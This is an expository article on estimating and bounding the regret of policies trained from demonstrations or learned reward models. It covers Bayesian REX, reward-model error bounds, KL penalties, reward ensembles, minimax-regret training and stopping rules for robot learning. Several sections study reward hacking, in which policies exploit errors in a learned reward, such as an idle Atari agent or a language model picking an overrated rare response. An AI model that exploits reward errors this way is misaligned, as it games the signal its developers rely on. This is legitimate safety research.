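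A pool works best with linear rewards, because one set of feature counts per policy is enough to compute its return under every reward function. The pool should include the evaluated policy, so that no estimate falls below zero. It also needs policies trained for different objectives. If the evaluated policy had far more training than the others, it may beat them under every reward function, and its estimated regret would then be zero mainly because the others are weak.

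Noise can instead make the regret estimate too high. Suppose a policy earns 0 or 10 with equal probability, so its expected return is 5. The best of ten runs is almost certainly 10, and an evaluator who takes that as the optimum overstates regret by 5. The evaluator can avoid this by running the chosen comparator again and averaging the new returns.

In the keys task of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, biased regret estimates misled ACCEL even more than they misled prioritised level replay, which, unlike ACCEL, cannot edit mazes. A more flexible search for high regret also has more freedom to exploit errors in the estimate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate policy to estimate the highest return, or using a value network's predictions.

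An upper bound on regret requires an optimistic comparator, a value at least as high as the optimal policy's. The evaluator can solve an easier problem, for example by letting a robot walk through walls, and use the best score in that problem. If that score is 12 in the example above, the true regret is between 1 and 5. Sometimes the reward scale provides such a bound without any planning. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a test in which the true reward is a classifier's probability that a text is positive. No policy can score above 1, so a language model that averages 0.9 has a regret of at most 0.1.

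### Bayesian REX

Standard Bayesian IRL has to plan even before the evaluation starts, because its likelihood depends on the optimal value of each action. Bayesian REX, the method that Brown and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids this by learning from preferences between recordings. The probability that a person prefers recording j to recording i is

exp(β R(j)) / [exp(β R(i)) + exp(β R(j))],

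where R(i) and R(j) are the total rewards in the two recordings. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and it requires only two sums, with no planning and no new runs.

The rewards come from a neural network that turns each screen into 64 numbers. Brown and colleagues trained it on the preferences and on several tasks that need no labels, such as predicting the next screen, the action between two screens, or how far apart in time two screens are. They then froze every layer except the last, so only that layer's weights w remain uncertain. The reward is R(s) = w·φ(s), where the features φ(s) are the 64 numbers for screen s.

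Because the features are fixed, the program adds them up only once for each recording. Suppose two recordings have totals of (3, 1) and (1, 2), and the person prefers the second. With β = 1, the weights (0.6, 0.8) give this preference a probability of 0.40, and the weights (−0.6, 0.8) give it 0.88. The random walk needs only calculations like these to decide whether to accept new weights. With 66 preferences, it generated 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes on a laptop.

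Evaluating a policy is equally quick. The evaluator runs the policy to estimate its expected feature counts, then multiplies them by the matrix of sampled weights. For 100,000 reward functions, the second step takes 6.4 million multiplications, which a computer does in a fraction of a second.

Brown and colleagues used these samples to rank Atari policies without showing the algorithm the game scores. They ranked each policy by the 5% quantile of its return, the value that its return falls below for only 5% of the sampled reward functions. Unlike regret, this measure does not compare the policy with another policy under the same reward function.

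In Beam Rider, a shooting game, they saved an agent at four stages of training. Both the mean return and the 5% quantile ranked the four policies correctly. They then added a policy that never presses a button, which scores nothing but survives until the emulator stops after 99,994 steps. Its mean predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of the four, because it earned about 0.001 per step on average under the sampled rewards, which added up over so many steps. Its 5% quantile was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the best of the four, so the lower tail revealed that the policy was exploiting the learned reward.

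The results for Breakout, in which the player breaks bricks with a ball, are less reassuring. Here the idle policy never releases the ball, and an agent learned the "trained" policy from the most probable reward function.

| Policy | True score | Mean predicted return | 5% quantile | 5% quantile after two more recordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
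| C | 27.7 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Trained | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
| Idle | 0.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −13.5 |

At first, ranking by the 5% quantile put the best policy last and the idle policy above A. The demonstrations had scored at most 32, so they provided little evidence about a player who reaches the top layers of bricks. Unfamiliar behaviour affected the quantile whether it was good or bad. The order became correct after Brown and colleagues added one recording of the best policy, ranked above all the demonstrations, and one of the idle policy, ranked below them.

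An evaluator could use the same samples to calculate regret against this pool. For each sampled reward function, regret would be the highest predicted return among the six policies minus the predicted return of the policy being evaluated. This would show whether −370 means that the policy did badly under a reward function where another did well, or that all six did badly.

The method also ranked human players. In Beam Rider, it ranked a player who moved and shot but tried not to hit any enemies below a poor player who was trying to do well, which matched their true scores of 176 and 396. In small grid worlds, Bayesian REX learned more than Bayesian IRL from ranked, imperfect demonstrations, but Bayesian IRL was clearly better when given more than five optimal demonstrations.

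The drawback of this faster method is that the posterior covers only the last layer. If the frozen network has discarded information the demonstrator cares about, no sampled reward function can account for it, and the policy's regret can look too low for the same reason as when a hand-written feature is missing.

Bayesian REX is now mainly of historical interest as an Atari method, but researchers still use its structure. PG-BROIL trained policies on its posterior, and the idea of an uncertain last layer has since been applied to language models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes versions that give a normal distribution over each response's reward in a single pass through the network. According to the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), such posteriors are mainly used to penalise uncertain rewards during training.

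### When a small reward error guarantees low regret

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, and the language model learns to write responses that score highly. Developers can measure the reward model's error on comparisons held out from training, but a small error does not guarantee that the trained policy will have low regret.

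Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that a sufficiently low expected error in the reward model guarantees low worst-case regret. They also prove that, for any fixed expected error, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model with that error to produce a policy with large regret. The two results are compatible because the error threshold that guarantees low regret depends on the data distribution.

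A simple case shows the dependence. Suppose a prompt has a finite list of responses, each with a probability of at least p in the data, and the reward model's average absolute error is ε. If the policy prefers a wrong response to the best one, the reward model's errors on these two responses must add up to at least the true difference between them. The data give each of these errors a weight of at least p, so

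regret ≤ ε/p.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A and B are ordinary, and C is a rare one that the reward model scores too highly.

| Response | Probability in the data | True reward | Learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.600 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 0.399 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 0.001 | 0 | 10 |

The expected error is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, which is small on a scale of 0 to 10. But a policy that maximises the learned reward always chooses C, so its regret is 8, the largest possible.

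For these data, an expected error below 0.008 would have prevented this, because the reward model has to overrate C by at least 8 before C overtakes A. If C were ten times rarer, the error would have to be below 0.0008. A long response from a language model can be far rarer still, so a guarantee that depends on the rarest response has little practical use.

The test weights errors by how often responses occur in the data, but regret depends on errors in the responses that the trained policy tends to produce. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore weights prediction errors to match the policy that results from training, and turns a bound on the weighted error into a bound on that policy's regret. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead retrains the reward model as the policy changes, giving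 more weight to comparisons that resemble the policy's current responses. This improved results on summarisation and chat, but it requires knowing how likely the original model was to write each response in the training data.

Limiting how far the policy may move from the data can restore a useful guarantee. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) shows that the policy with the smallest worst-case regret in a restricted class has regret of at most 2εC. Here C is the largest difference between the probabilities that two relevant policies give a response, divided by that response's probability in the data. In the three-response example, C can be as high as 1,000, which gives a bound of 20, too large to be useful. If no policy may choose a response more than ten times as often as the data do, C is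 10 and the bound is 0.2. However, the bound covers only regret relative to the best policy in the restricted class.

### Staying close to a reference policy

In RLHF, developers usually limit movement with a penalty rather than a strict cap. They subtract κ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities are from those of a reference policy, usually the model before this training. The best policy for the penalised objective gives each response y a probability proportional to

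π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/κ),

where π_ref is the reference policy and r is the learned reward.

Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist with such penalties. The formula suggests why. Making a response rarer reduces its weight proportionally, but raising its learned reward increases it exponentially. The table uses κ = 1, keeps the expected error at 0.01, and takes the data distribution as the reference policy.

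| Reference probability of C | Learned reward of C | Probability of C after training | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.012 | 0.19 |
| 0.0005 | 20 | 0.992 | 7.94 |

The reference policy has a regret of about 1.2, so training reduces regret in the first case and greatly increases it in the second. An evaluator who measured only the expected error could not tell the two cases apart. Strengthening the penalty to κ = 4 lowers the regret in the second case to 0.81, but a stronger penalty does not solve the problem in general. If C has a reference probability of 1 in 6,000 and a learned reward of 60, the expected error is still 0.01, and with the same penalty the policy again chooses C about 99% of the time.

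The example depends on the learned reward having no upper limit. If the developers cap it at 10, a sufficiently rare response can no longer dominate at a fixed κ. It can still dominate if the penalty is weakened. In the first case, lowering κ from 1 to 0.2 raises the probability of C to 97%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that the true reward after training falls further below the ideal as the reward error grows and the penalty shrinks.

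A small KL divergence is not always enough either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are not very rare. Suppose the reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the reference policy. A policy that produces responses with errors above t with probability 10/t raises the average learned reward by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the reference is about 0.08 for t = 1,000 and about 0.00015 for t = 1,000,000, yet its true reward need not improve at all.

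Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They tested two open reward models, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. For one model, they also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. This suggests that the extreme case was not a problem for those models, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of the true reward.

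### Reward uncertainty in language-model training

Many researchers try to prevent such failures by training several reward models, an ensemble, or by estimating a distribution over rewards. Most of this work measures disagreement or return. Neither is a reliable guide to regret, as two small ensembles show:

| Ensemble | Response | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 | Regret under model 1 | Regret under model 2 |
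| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | A | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First | B | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | A | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | B | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

In the first ensemble, the models' scores for each response differ by 8 points, but both models score A highest. In the second, the scores differ by only 1 point, but every response has a regret of 1 under one of the models.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares reward models by their accuracy and the quality of their uncertainty estimates. It leaves out policy training because the details of training would make it hard to tell which estimates are good. Its results can help an evaluator choose a reward model, but they do not show how much return a policy would lose.

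Other methods subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the reward. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) does this during training, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does it when picking the best of several responses from a finished model. Hahami and colleagues show that several common rules for combining an ensemble are special cases or approximations of one formula,

r_safe = −κ log E[exp(−r/κ)],

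where E averages over the reward models. A large κ gives the average score and a κ near zero gives the lowest. For scores that follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the average minus the variance divided by 2κ.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 1 and two score it at −1. The average is 0.6, and with κ = 1 the formula gives 0.18. With κ = 0.1 it gives −0.84, while the variance rule gives −2.96, far below the lowest score of −1. The variance is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble, with a relative error of about 71% for five models. These calculations estimate how low the reward of one response could be, not its regret.

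*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward errors, but it too measures success by reward. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) comes closer to regret. Its theory gives an upper bound on the shortfall from the optimum, but its experiments plot reward against KL divergence.

Wang and colleagues train on regret directly. For each prompt, they allow the reward model's errors to add up to at most b across all responses. The worst-case regret of a policy π then has a closed form:

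b + max over i of (rᵢ − bπᵢ) − Σ πᵢrᵢ,

where rᵢ is the learned reward of response i and πᵢ its probability. The worst error adds the whole of b to a single response that has a high learned reward and that the policy rarely chooses.

With learned rewards of 3, 2 and 0 and b = 2, three policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Probabilities | Lowest return | Worst-case regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
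| Highest learned reward | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maximin return | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Minimax regret | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The maximin-return policy chooses the top two responses with equal probability, which limits the damage if either is overrated. This split doesn't depend on which of the two has the higher learned reward, and here the policy has the largest worst-case regret of the three. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the responses correctly, the minimax-regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the maximin policy.

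The formula requires a maximum over all possible responses, which are too many to list. The algorithm therefore replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation and estimates it from a small group of sampled responses. If the most important response has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a group of eight contains it less than 1% of the time. The estimate therefore cannot guarantee that the trained model has low worst-case regret, for much the same reason that a pool of policies cannot if it lacks the best one.

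In their main experiment, they trained a language model with half a billion parameters and scored it with a larger reward model not used in training. For each method, the table gives the highest average improvement over the initial model, as scored by the held-out reward model, and the improvement on the training reward model at the same KL divergence from the initial model. The last column subtracts each held-out result from the highest one, treating the trained models as the pool of policies to compare.

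| Method | Improvement on the training reward model | Improvement on the held-out reward model | Shortfall from the best method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimax regret | 2.53 | 1.43 | 0 |
| GRPO, a standard method | 2.80 | 1.27 | 0.16 |
| PPO, a standard method | 2.35 | 1.20 | 0.23 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 2.66 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Ensemble average | 2.55 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Maximin return | 2.55 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

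The held-out scores are returns relative to a baseline, so this experiment does not measure regret either. Apart from noise, the shortfalls are lower bounds on regret under the held-out reward model. Minimax regret's shortfall of zero means only that none of the other methods scored higher.

Wang and colleagues also picked the best point in each run with the held-out model and tuned their method's settings with a stronger reward model than the one used for training. Developers would not have this advantage with the true objective. The held-out model is itself a learned approximation of human preferences, so a policy could do well on it and still have high regret under real users' preferences. An evaluator could test this further by scoring the same policies with several independent reward models, measuring how far each policy falls short of the best one under each model, and reporting each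 policy's largest shortfall.

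## Using regret to judge agents that learn from demonstrations

An evaluator can use a regret bound to choose among finished policies, decide whether the demonstrations are sufficient, and pick the next demonstration to request. In their 2017 companion paper, Brown and Niekum had already named three safety problems for robots that learn from people: judging the current policy, improving it, and knowing when the demonstrations ensure a desired level of safety.

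### Choosing among policies

To compare policies, the evaluator computes a quantile bound for each one from the same reward posterior and prefers the policy with the lowest bound. Brown and Niekum tried this in a driving simulator. A car travels faster than the traffic on a three-lane highway and can move left, move right or stay in its lane. The reward is a weighted sum of six features. Five record the car's lane, counting the ground on each side of the road as a lane, and the sixth records whether the car is in a collision. In the single 100-step demonstration, the driver avoided other cars, stayed on the road and otherwise changed lanes at random.

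All three candidates stay on the road. "Right-safe" avoids collisions and prefers the right lane, "on-road" ignores other cars, and "nasty" tries to hit them. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions, with 95% confidence for the quantile bound.

| Policy | Collisions | Bound on 0.95 quantile of regret | Feature-count bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right-safe | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| On-road | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
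| Nasty | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The quantile bound ranks the policies correctly, but the feature-count bound ranks the only collision-free policy last, below one that deliberately hits cars.

The feature-count bound can penalise a harmless difference in lane choice more than a dangerous difference in collisions, because it is the largest gap between the policy's and the demonstrator's count of any one feature. In a rough calculation with γ = 0.9, the discounted counts of the five lanes always add up to 10, and a demonstrator who changes lanes at random has a count of about 3.3 in each highway lane. A policy that never leaves the right lane has a count of 10 there, a gap of 6.7. A policy that changes lanes at random and collides on 14% of steps has almost no gap in any lane and a gap of only 1.4 in collisions.

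The reward function that produces the gap of 6.7 penalises driving in the right lane and ignores collisions. Such a reward function has low posterior probability because the demonstrator often drove in the right lane and kept moving out of the way of other cars. Right-safe still has a bound of 0.85 because one demonstration cannot rule out a reward function that mildly penalises driving in the right lane.

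This is an easy test, because the three policies differ so much. Even so, only 0.24 separates the bounds for right-safe and on-road, so a single repetition could put them in the wrong order. A hospital that compares two versions of the same controller has a harder problem. It should compare the policies under each sampled reward function instead of comparing two quantiles. The optimal return cancels in this comparison:

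Regret(π₁, R) − Regret(π₂, R) = V(π₂, R) − V(π₁, R).

Suppose one controller has regrets of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90 under three reward functions, and another has 0.15, 0.55 and 0.95 under the same three. Their quantiles are so close that sampling error could hide the difference, but the first controller is better under every reward function. The evaluator can check this without solving a planning problem.

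If no candidate is good enough, the evaluator can use the bound to improve one. In a grid world of white and red cells, Brown and Niekum started with the policy optimal for the most likely reward function, under which red was only slightly worse than white. They then changed one action at a time to lower the 0.99 quantile of regret, and arrived at a policy that avoided red cells. However, this kind of search can miss improvements that require changing several actions at once.

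### Deciding when demonstrations suffice

Trinh and colleagues used the bound as a stopping rule. After each demonstration, the robot updates the reward posterior, plans for the most probable reward function, and computes an upper bound on the 0.95 quantile of that policy's normalised regret (its regret divided by a random policy's regret). If the bound is above a threshold the user chose, the robot asks for another demonstration. Otherwise, it tells the user it has enough demonstrations.

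The experiments tested thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 in four simulated environments. A grid world and a driving task had a finite number of states, and each demonstration was one action in one state. A lander and a world with lava had continuous states, and each demonstration was a whole trajectory.

They compared the rule with two simpler ones. Under the convergence rule, the robot stops when its policy has stayed the same for a set number of demonstrations in a row. Under the validation rule, it sets some demonstrations aside and stops when its policy matches them exactly. The F1 score used to judge the rules reaches 1 only if the robot stops whenever its true normalised regret is below the threshold and never stops when that regret is above the threshold.

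In the discrete environments, the regret rule had an F1 score near 1.00 at every threshold and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the validation rule. The convergence rule needed fewer demonstrations than the regret rule, with a median difference of 12%, but its F1 score was much lower. A policy can stop changing because several demonstrations in a row convey the same information. In the continuous environments, the regret rule needed far fewer demonstrations than either of the other rules. Its F1 scores were significantly higher than the convergence rule's but not significantly higher than the validation rule's.

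Trinh and colleagues also tested a version that stops requesting demonstrations when a lower bound on the improvement over a baseline policy exceeds a threshold. In the discrete environments, its F1 score fell from 1.00 when the required improvement was 20% to 0.95 when it was 60%, because the robot more often kept asking for demonstrations when it already had enough. In the continuous environments, the score stayed at 0.99. This version needed demonstrations in 67% of the states in the discrete environments and about six demonstrations in the continuous ones, similar to the numbers for normalised regret.

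Two thirds of all states is a lot, since on a grid of 25 cells it would leave only about eight where the robot has to generalise. But older guarantees require far more demonstrations. To reach a threshold of 0.1 in a common set of grid worlds, Abbeel and Ng's formula requires about 1.6 million demonstrations, and Syed and Schapire's about 3.7 million.

Simulated demonstrators may not behave like people, so Trinh and colleagues recruited 11 participants from a university campus. Each used an online interface to teach a robot in the grid world and in the driving task, once with each stopping rule. They did not know which rule was in use. They were given a reward function in the grid world and designed their own in the driving task. When the robot signalled that it had enough demonstrations, they rated from 1 to 5 how well its policy matched what they had intended. The threshold for normalised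 regret was 0.3.

| Task and measure | Regret rule | Convergence rule | Validation rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid world: share of states demonstrated | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Grid world: rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: share of states demonstrated | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Driving: rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The regret rule required significantly fewer demonstrated states in both tasks. It also had the highest average ratings, but the differences were not statistically significant (p was between 0.05 and 0.1 in each task). With 11 participants, the study doesn't establish whether users prefer the resulting policies. Ratings are also a weak substitute for regret, because a participant who looks at a map of the robot's actions may overlook a serious mistake in one corner.

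At the same threshold, the participants needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated demonstrators. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people chose informative states, whereas the simulations used random states. The participants made mistakes in 14% of grid-world demonstrations and 8% of driving demonstrations, even though they had written the driving objectives themselves.

### Repeated checks and wrong models

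A robot that checks its bound after every demonstration, and stops the first time the bound looks good enough, has many chances to stop by mistake. This is not a problem if the prior and the model of the demonstrator are right. Whenever the robot stops, the posterior probability that its regret is below the threshold is at least 95%, so over many nurses drawn from the prior, at most about 5% of stops are wrong.

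Sampling error requires a separate correction because each check uses a new sample of reward functions. With up to 20 checks, the evaluator can divide δ by 20. For 1,000 independent samples and α = 0.95, this moves the bound from the 962nd smallest regret to the 969th.

No such correction helps if the model is wrong. In the terrain example, suppose the ratio of the white penalty to the red penalty is either 1 to 3 or 1 to 9, with equal prior probability, and the evaluator assumes β = 5. The robot plans for the more probable ratio and stops once that ratio has a probability of at least 95%, because the 0.95 quantile of its regret is then 0. The true ratio is 1 to 9, so if the robot stops when 1 to 3 is the more probable ratio, it takes the shortcut from the second starting point and has a regret of 0.38.

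A nurse who follows the Boltzmann model with this ratio and β = 5 goes straight on by mistake about 5% of the time. An absent-minded nurse does so 15% of the time. The table gives the probability that the robot certifies the shortcut within 20 demonstrations if it counts every demonstration as separate evidence.

| Nurse | One check, after 20 demonstrations | A check after every demonstration |
| --- | --- | --- |
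| Follows the model | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Absent-minded | 17% | 29% |

With the absent-minded nurse, about 35% of the certificates the robot issues are wrong. Two mistakes in the first four demonstrations are enough to make it stop, and this happens 11% of the time. The robot then never sees the later demonstrations that might have corrected the error.

A bad prior can cause the same damage even sooner. If the prior gives the ratio 1 to 9 a probability of only 3%, the robot can certify the shortcut before it has seen any demonstrations.

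Trinh and colleagues ran the whole stopping procedure in their noise test. On average, the share of correct decisions stayed above 95% until around 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. The false positive rate, which is the rate of dangerous errors, rose faster and passed 5% when around 20% were suboptimal. The number of demonstrations the robot requested stayed within about 6% across all noise levels. A nurse therefore cannot tell from how many demonstrations the robot requests that her mistakes are misleading it.

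When simulating nurses to measure coverage, an evaluator should likewise let the robot stop when its stopping rule is met and record how often it stops wrongly. Checking coverage only after a fixed number of demonstrations would have given 17% instead of 29% for the absent-minded nurse. It also helps to require a minimum number of demonstrations, and to collect a few more after the robot stops and recompute the bound.

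### Asking where the regret is highest

If the bound is still too high, Brown and colleagues let the robot choose what should be demonstrated next. It asks what to do in the starting state where the 0.95 quantile of its regret is highest. It then adds the answer to its data, plans again for the most probable reward function, and repeats the process until the highest quantile falls below a threshold. This test is stricter than one on average regret because every starting state has to meet the threshold.

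Older methods query the states where the demonstrator's action is most uncertain. This can waste queries. In one of the grid worlds, every route from the rightmost cells crosses a blue cell, so the penalty for crossing blue does not affect the best route from there. After a first query in this area, an uncertainty-based method queried another state next to a blue cell, while the regret-based method queried a state next to a yellow one.

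In 8 by 8 grid worlds with 48 features, the regret-based questions reduced the robot's loss faster than random or uncertainty-based ones. Brown and colleagues also tested questions in which the robot shows a short run from its riskiest state and the person marks the good and bad parts. ARC, an older method that chooses the most informative run, learned more from each question but took about 866 seconds to choose one, compared with 0.01 seconds for the regret-based method. The regret-based questions were only slightly better than random ones in this test, apparently because dense features and rewards made almost any question informative. Their advantage was much larger in a world with sparse features and rewards and only a few informative starting states. In a similar world where the robot could start in any state, random questions needed on average 3.45 times more demonstrations than regret-based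 questions to bring the worst loss from any state below 0.01.

In another test, which is closer to household work, a robot learns where to put a flower vase on a table with four other objects, or a spoon on a table where one of the objects is a bowl. The reward for a position depends on its distance from each object and from fixed points on the table. Placement error is the distance between the robot's choice and the best position under a sampled reward function. The robot generates 50 random arrangements and requests a demonstration in the one with the highest 0.95 quantile of this error. Over 100 trials, these requests led to smaller errors than random ones. On average, the quantile bound also stayed above the largest actual error and became tighter with more demonstrations.

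Trinh and colleagues combined such questions with their stopping rule in the two discrete environments. The robot needed about 13% fewer states than with randomly chosen demonstrations, and it judged just as accurately when it had enough demonstrations. The saving was 60% in the user study, where people chose the demonstrations themselves. The two figures come from different demonstrators, but they suggest that letting the robot choose every question may be wasteful when a competent teacher is available.

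### When the mistake comes later

The regret from a state includes the reward lost through every mistake that follows. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) point out in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robot may therefore ask about the start of a route when the serious mistake comes later.

They illustrate this with two states. In state A, one action earns 2 and the other −2, and both lead to state B. In B, one action earns 10 and the other −10, and the task ends. The robot knows these amounts but not which action earns which. With γ = 0.9, its regret from B is 20 if it has chosen the wrong action there, and its regret from A is 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 if it has chosen wrongly in both states. The 0.9 quantile is therefore 22 for A and 20 for B, so the robot asks about A. (The paper works with half these regrets, which doesn't change the order.)

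If the robot is equally likely to start in either state, its mean regret is 10.5. A correct answer about A lowers it to 9.5, and a correct answer about B lowers it to 1.

This problem arises only if the demonstrator answers with a single action. A full demonstration from A would also show what to do in B. But if the route is long or random, even a full demonstration may not reach the state where the robot is wrong.

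Bajgar and colleagues replace regret from a state with immediate regret, which is what the robot loses by its action in that state if it acts optimally afterwards:

max over a of Q(s, a, R) − Q(s, π(s), R).

In the example, the immediate regret is at most 4 in A and at most 20 in B. The method is called PAC-EIG. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that the policy's regret is below ε with probability α. This essentially requires its quantile regret to be at most ε. EIG stands for "expected information gain", which measures how much a demonstration is likely to reduce uncertainty.

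For each state, the method compares the robot's action with every alternative under many sampled reward functions. The robot's action is "correct" if the alternative is no better, "approximately correct" if the alternative is better by less than (1 − γ)ε, and "not correct" if it is better by at least that much. The threshold includes the factor 1 − γ because losses of at most (1 − γ)ε per step add up to at most ε over the whole run after discounting. The method then simulates the demonstrations a nurse might give from each starting state, and the robot requests one from the state where the simulated demonstrations reveal the most about these labels.

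A method for choosing what to ask should seek information about how the robot's action compares with each alternative separately, rather than about its total regret. Suppose one action returns 0, and of two others one returns 50 and the other −100, but the robot does not know which is which. It sensibly chooses the first, and its regret is certainly 50. A method that seeks information about total regret would therefore not ask anything, even though one answer could remove the whole loss. The separate comparisons are uncertain, because either alternative may be the one that returns 50, so a method that uses them would have a reason to ask.

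Bajgar and colleagues prove that as long as no policy meets the PAC requirement, some question has an expected information gain above a fixed minimum. The initial uncertainty is finite, so the questions must eventually succeed. The expected number of questions is at most

4 ln 3 × A³(A − 1)⁴S² / [(1 − α)(1 − e^(−β(1 − γ)ε))²],

where A is the number of actions and S the number of states. For a grid with 100 states, five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.9, this is about nine trillion. In an experiment with these settings, about 50 questions were enough. The paper does not claim that the bound is tight. Its value is in showing that the method cannot get stuck on uninformative questions forever.

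The proof assumes that the states and actions are finite, the transition probabilities are known, and the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with a known β. The guarantee concerns regret under the posterior, so it fails in the same way as the stopping rule if the prior or the model of the nurse's mistakes is wrong.

Bajgar and colleagues tested PAC-EIG in three kinds of grid world, with 16 random versions of each. One kind has a "jail" state that the agent can never leave. An earlier method for requesting whole trajectories always requested demonstrations from the jail, because all actions are equally good there and a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses among them at random, so it never learned anything useful. PAC-EIG led to an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in every version.

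The comparison with the quantile rule of Brown and colleagues was much closer. When the robot could start anywhere in an 8 by 8 grid, PAC-EIG and the quantile rule performed about equally well. In a 10 by 10 grid with only two starting states, a variant of PAC-EIG that weights each state by how often the robot visits it was clearly better, and reached zero true regret by the 50th question. Without the weighting, PAC-EIG did about as well as the quantile rule, so the advantage in this test came from the weighting, not from the switch to immediate regret. Bajgar and colleagues themselves call the quantile rule a strong option.

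An evaluator can reasonably default to the quantile rule when the demonstrator can give whole trajectories. PAC-EIG with weighting is more attractive when each answer is a single action or the robot starts from only a few places. The computation needed to choose the question hardly matters, because nearly all of the computing time goes to sampling the posterior, which took from 5 seconds to about 5 minutes per question in these experiments.

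### What an evaluation report should state

A reader who sees only "normalised regret is at most 0.24" cannot tell what the evaluator has established. An evaluation report should state every choice that could change this number. The table gives invented entries for the hospital robot.

| Item | Example entry |
| --- | --- |
| Reward class | Linear in white ground, red ground and noise; penalties of at least 0 that sum to 1 |
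| Prior | Uniform over the penalties; repeated with a log-uniform prior |
| β | 5, estimated from a task with an agreed best solution; repeated with 2 and 10 |
| Comparator | Exact optimum for each sampled reward function, averaged over nine starting positions |
| Normalisation | Divided by the random policy's regret; unscaled regret also given |
| α | 0.95, with 95% confidence |
| Sample count | 1,000 reward functions with an effective sample size of 400; bound taken at the 968th smallest regret |
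| Coverage test | 200 simulated nurses, including the stopping rule; the bound held for 191 |
| Threshold | 0.3, fixed before the first demonstration; 14 checks |

The threshold and α need the most care. According to Trinh and colleagues, the demonstrator chooses both, and α is usually 0.95. If the evaluator chooses them after seeing the results, almost any policy can pass. The report should therefore say when the evaluator fixed them and how many policies and checks the evaluator tried before the reported one.

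If the bound varies with the prior or β, the report should give the whole range and base the decision on the highest value that the evidence cannot rule out. If the comparator is only the best policy the evaluator could train, the report must state this.

It also helps to describe in words the reward functions that produce the highest regrets. A nurse can confirm or reject the statement "The robot does badly if noise matters more than half as much as everything else together," but she can't do that with a quantile alone.

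Most of the evidence for these procedures comes from simulations. Brown and colleagues tried the reward functions learned in the table-setting task on a real robot in various arrangements, but their measured results came from synthetic demonstrations. In the study by Trinh and colleagues, 11 people taught simulated agents by choosing actions on a screen. Neither study measured how often a bound held when a person had taught a physical robot.

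Real tasks also pose difficulties that the simulations avoid. Trinh and colleagues assume that the robot and the demonstrator share the same features, that the robot can translate the person's movements into its own, and that it can find a good policy for any reward function. They call these assumptions strong but consider them realistic given recent research. They also suggest a calibration stage before the demonstrations to estimate how reliable each demonstrator is and set β accordingly.

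A hospital could test a bound on a small scale before relying on it. Several nurses would agree on explicit weights for speed, comfort and noise, then demonstrate the task with a dummy in place of the patient. Knowing the weights, the evaluator could compute the robot's true regret and compare it with the bound. The demonstrations would contain the nurses' real mistakes instead of simulated ones, though the test would not show whether the agreed weights capture everything the nurses care about.
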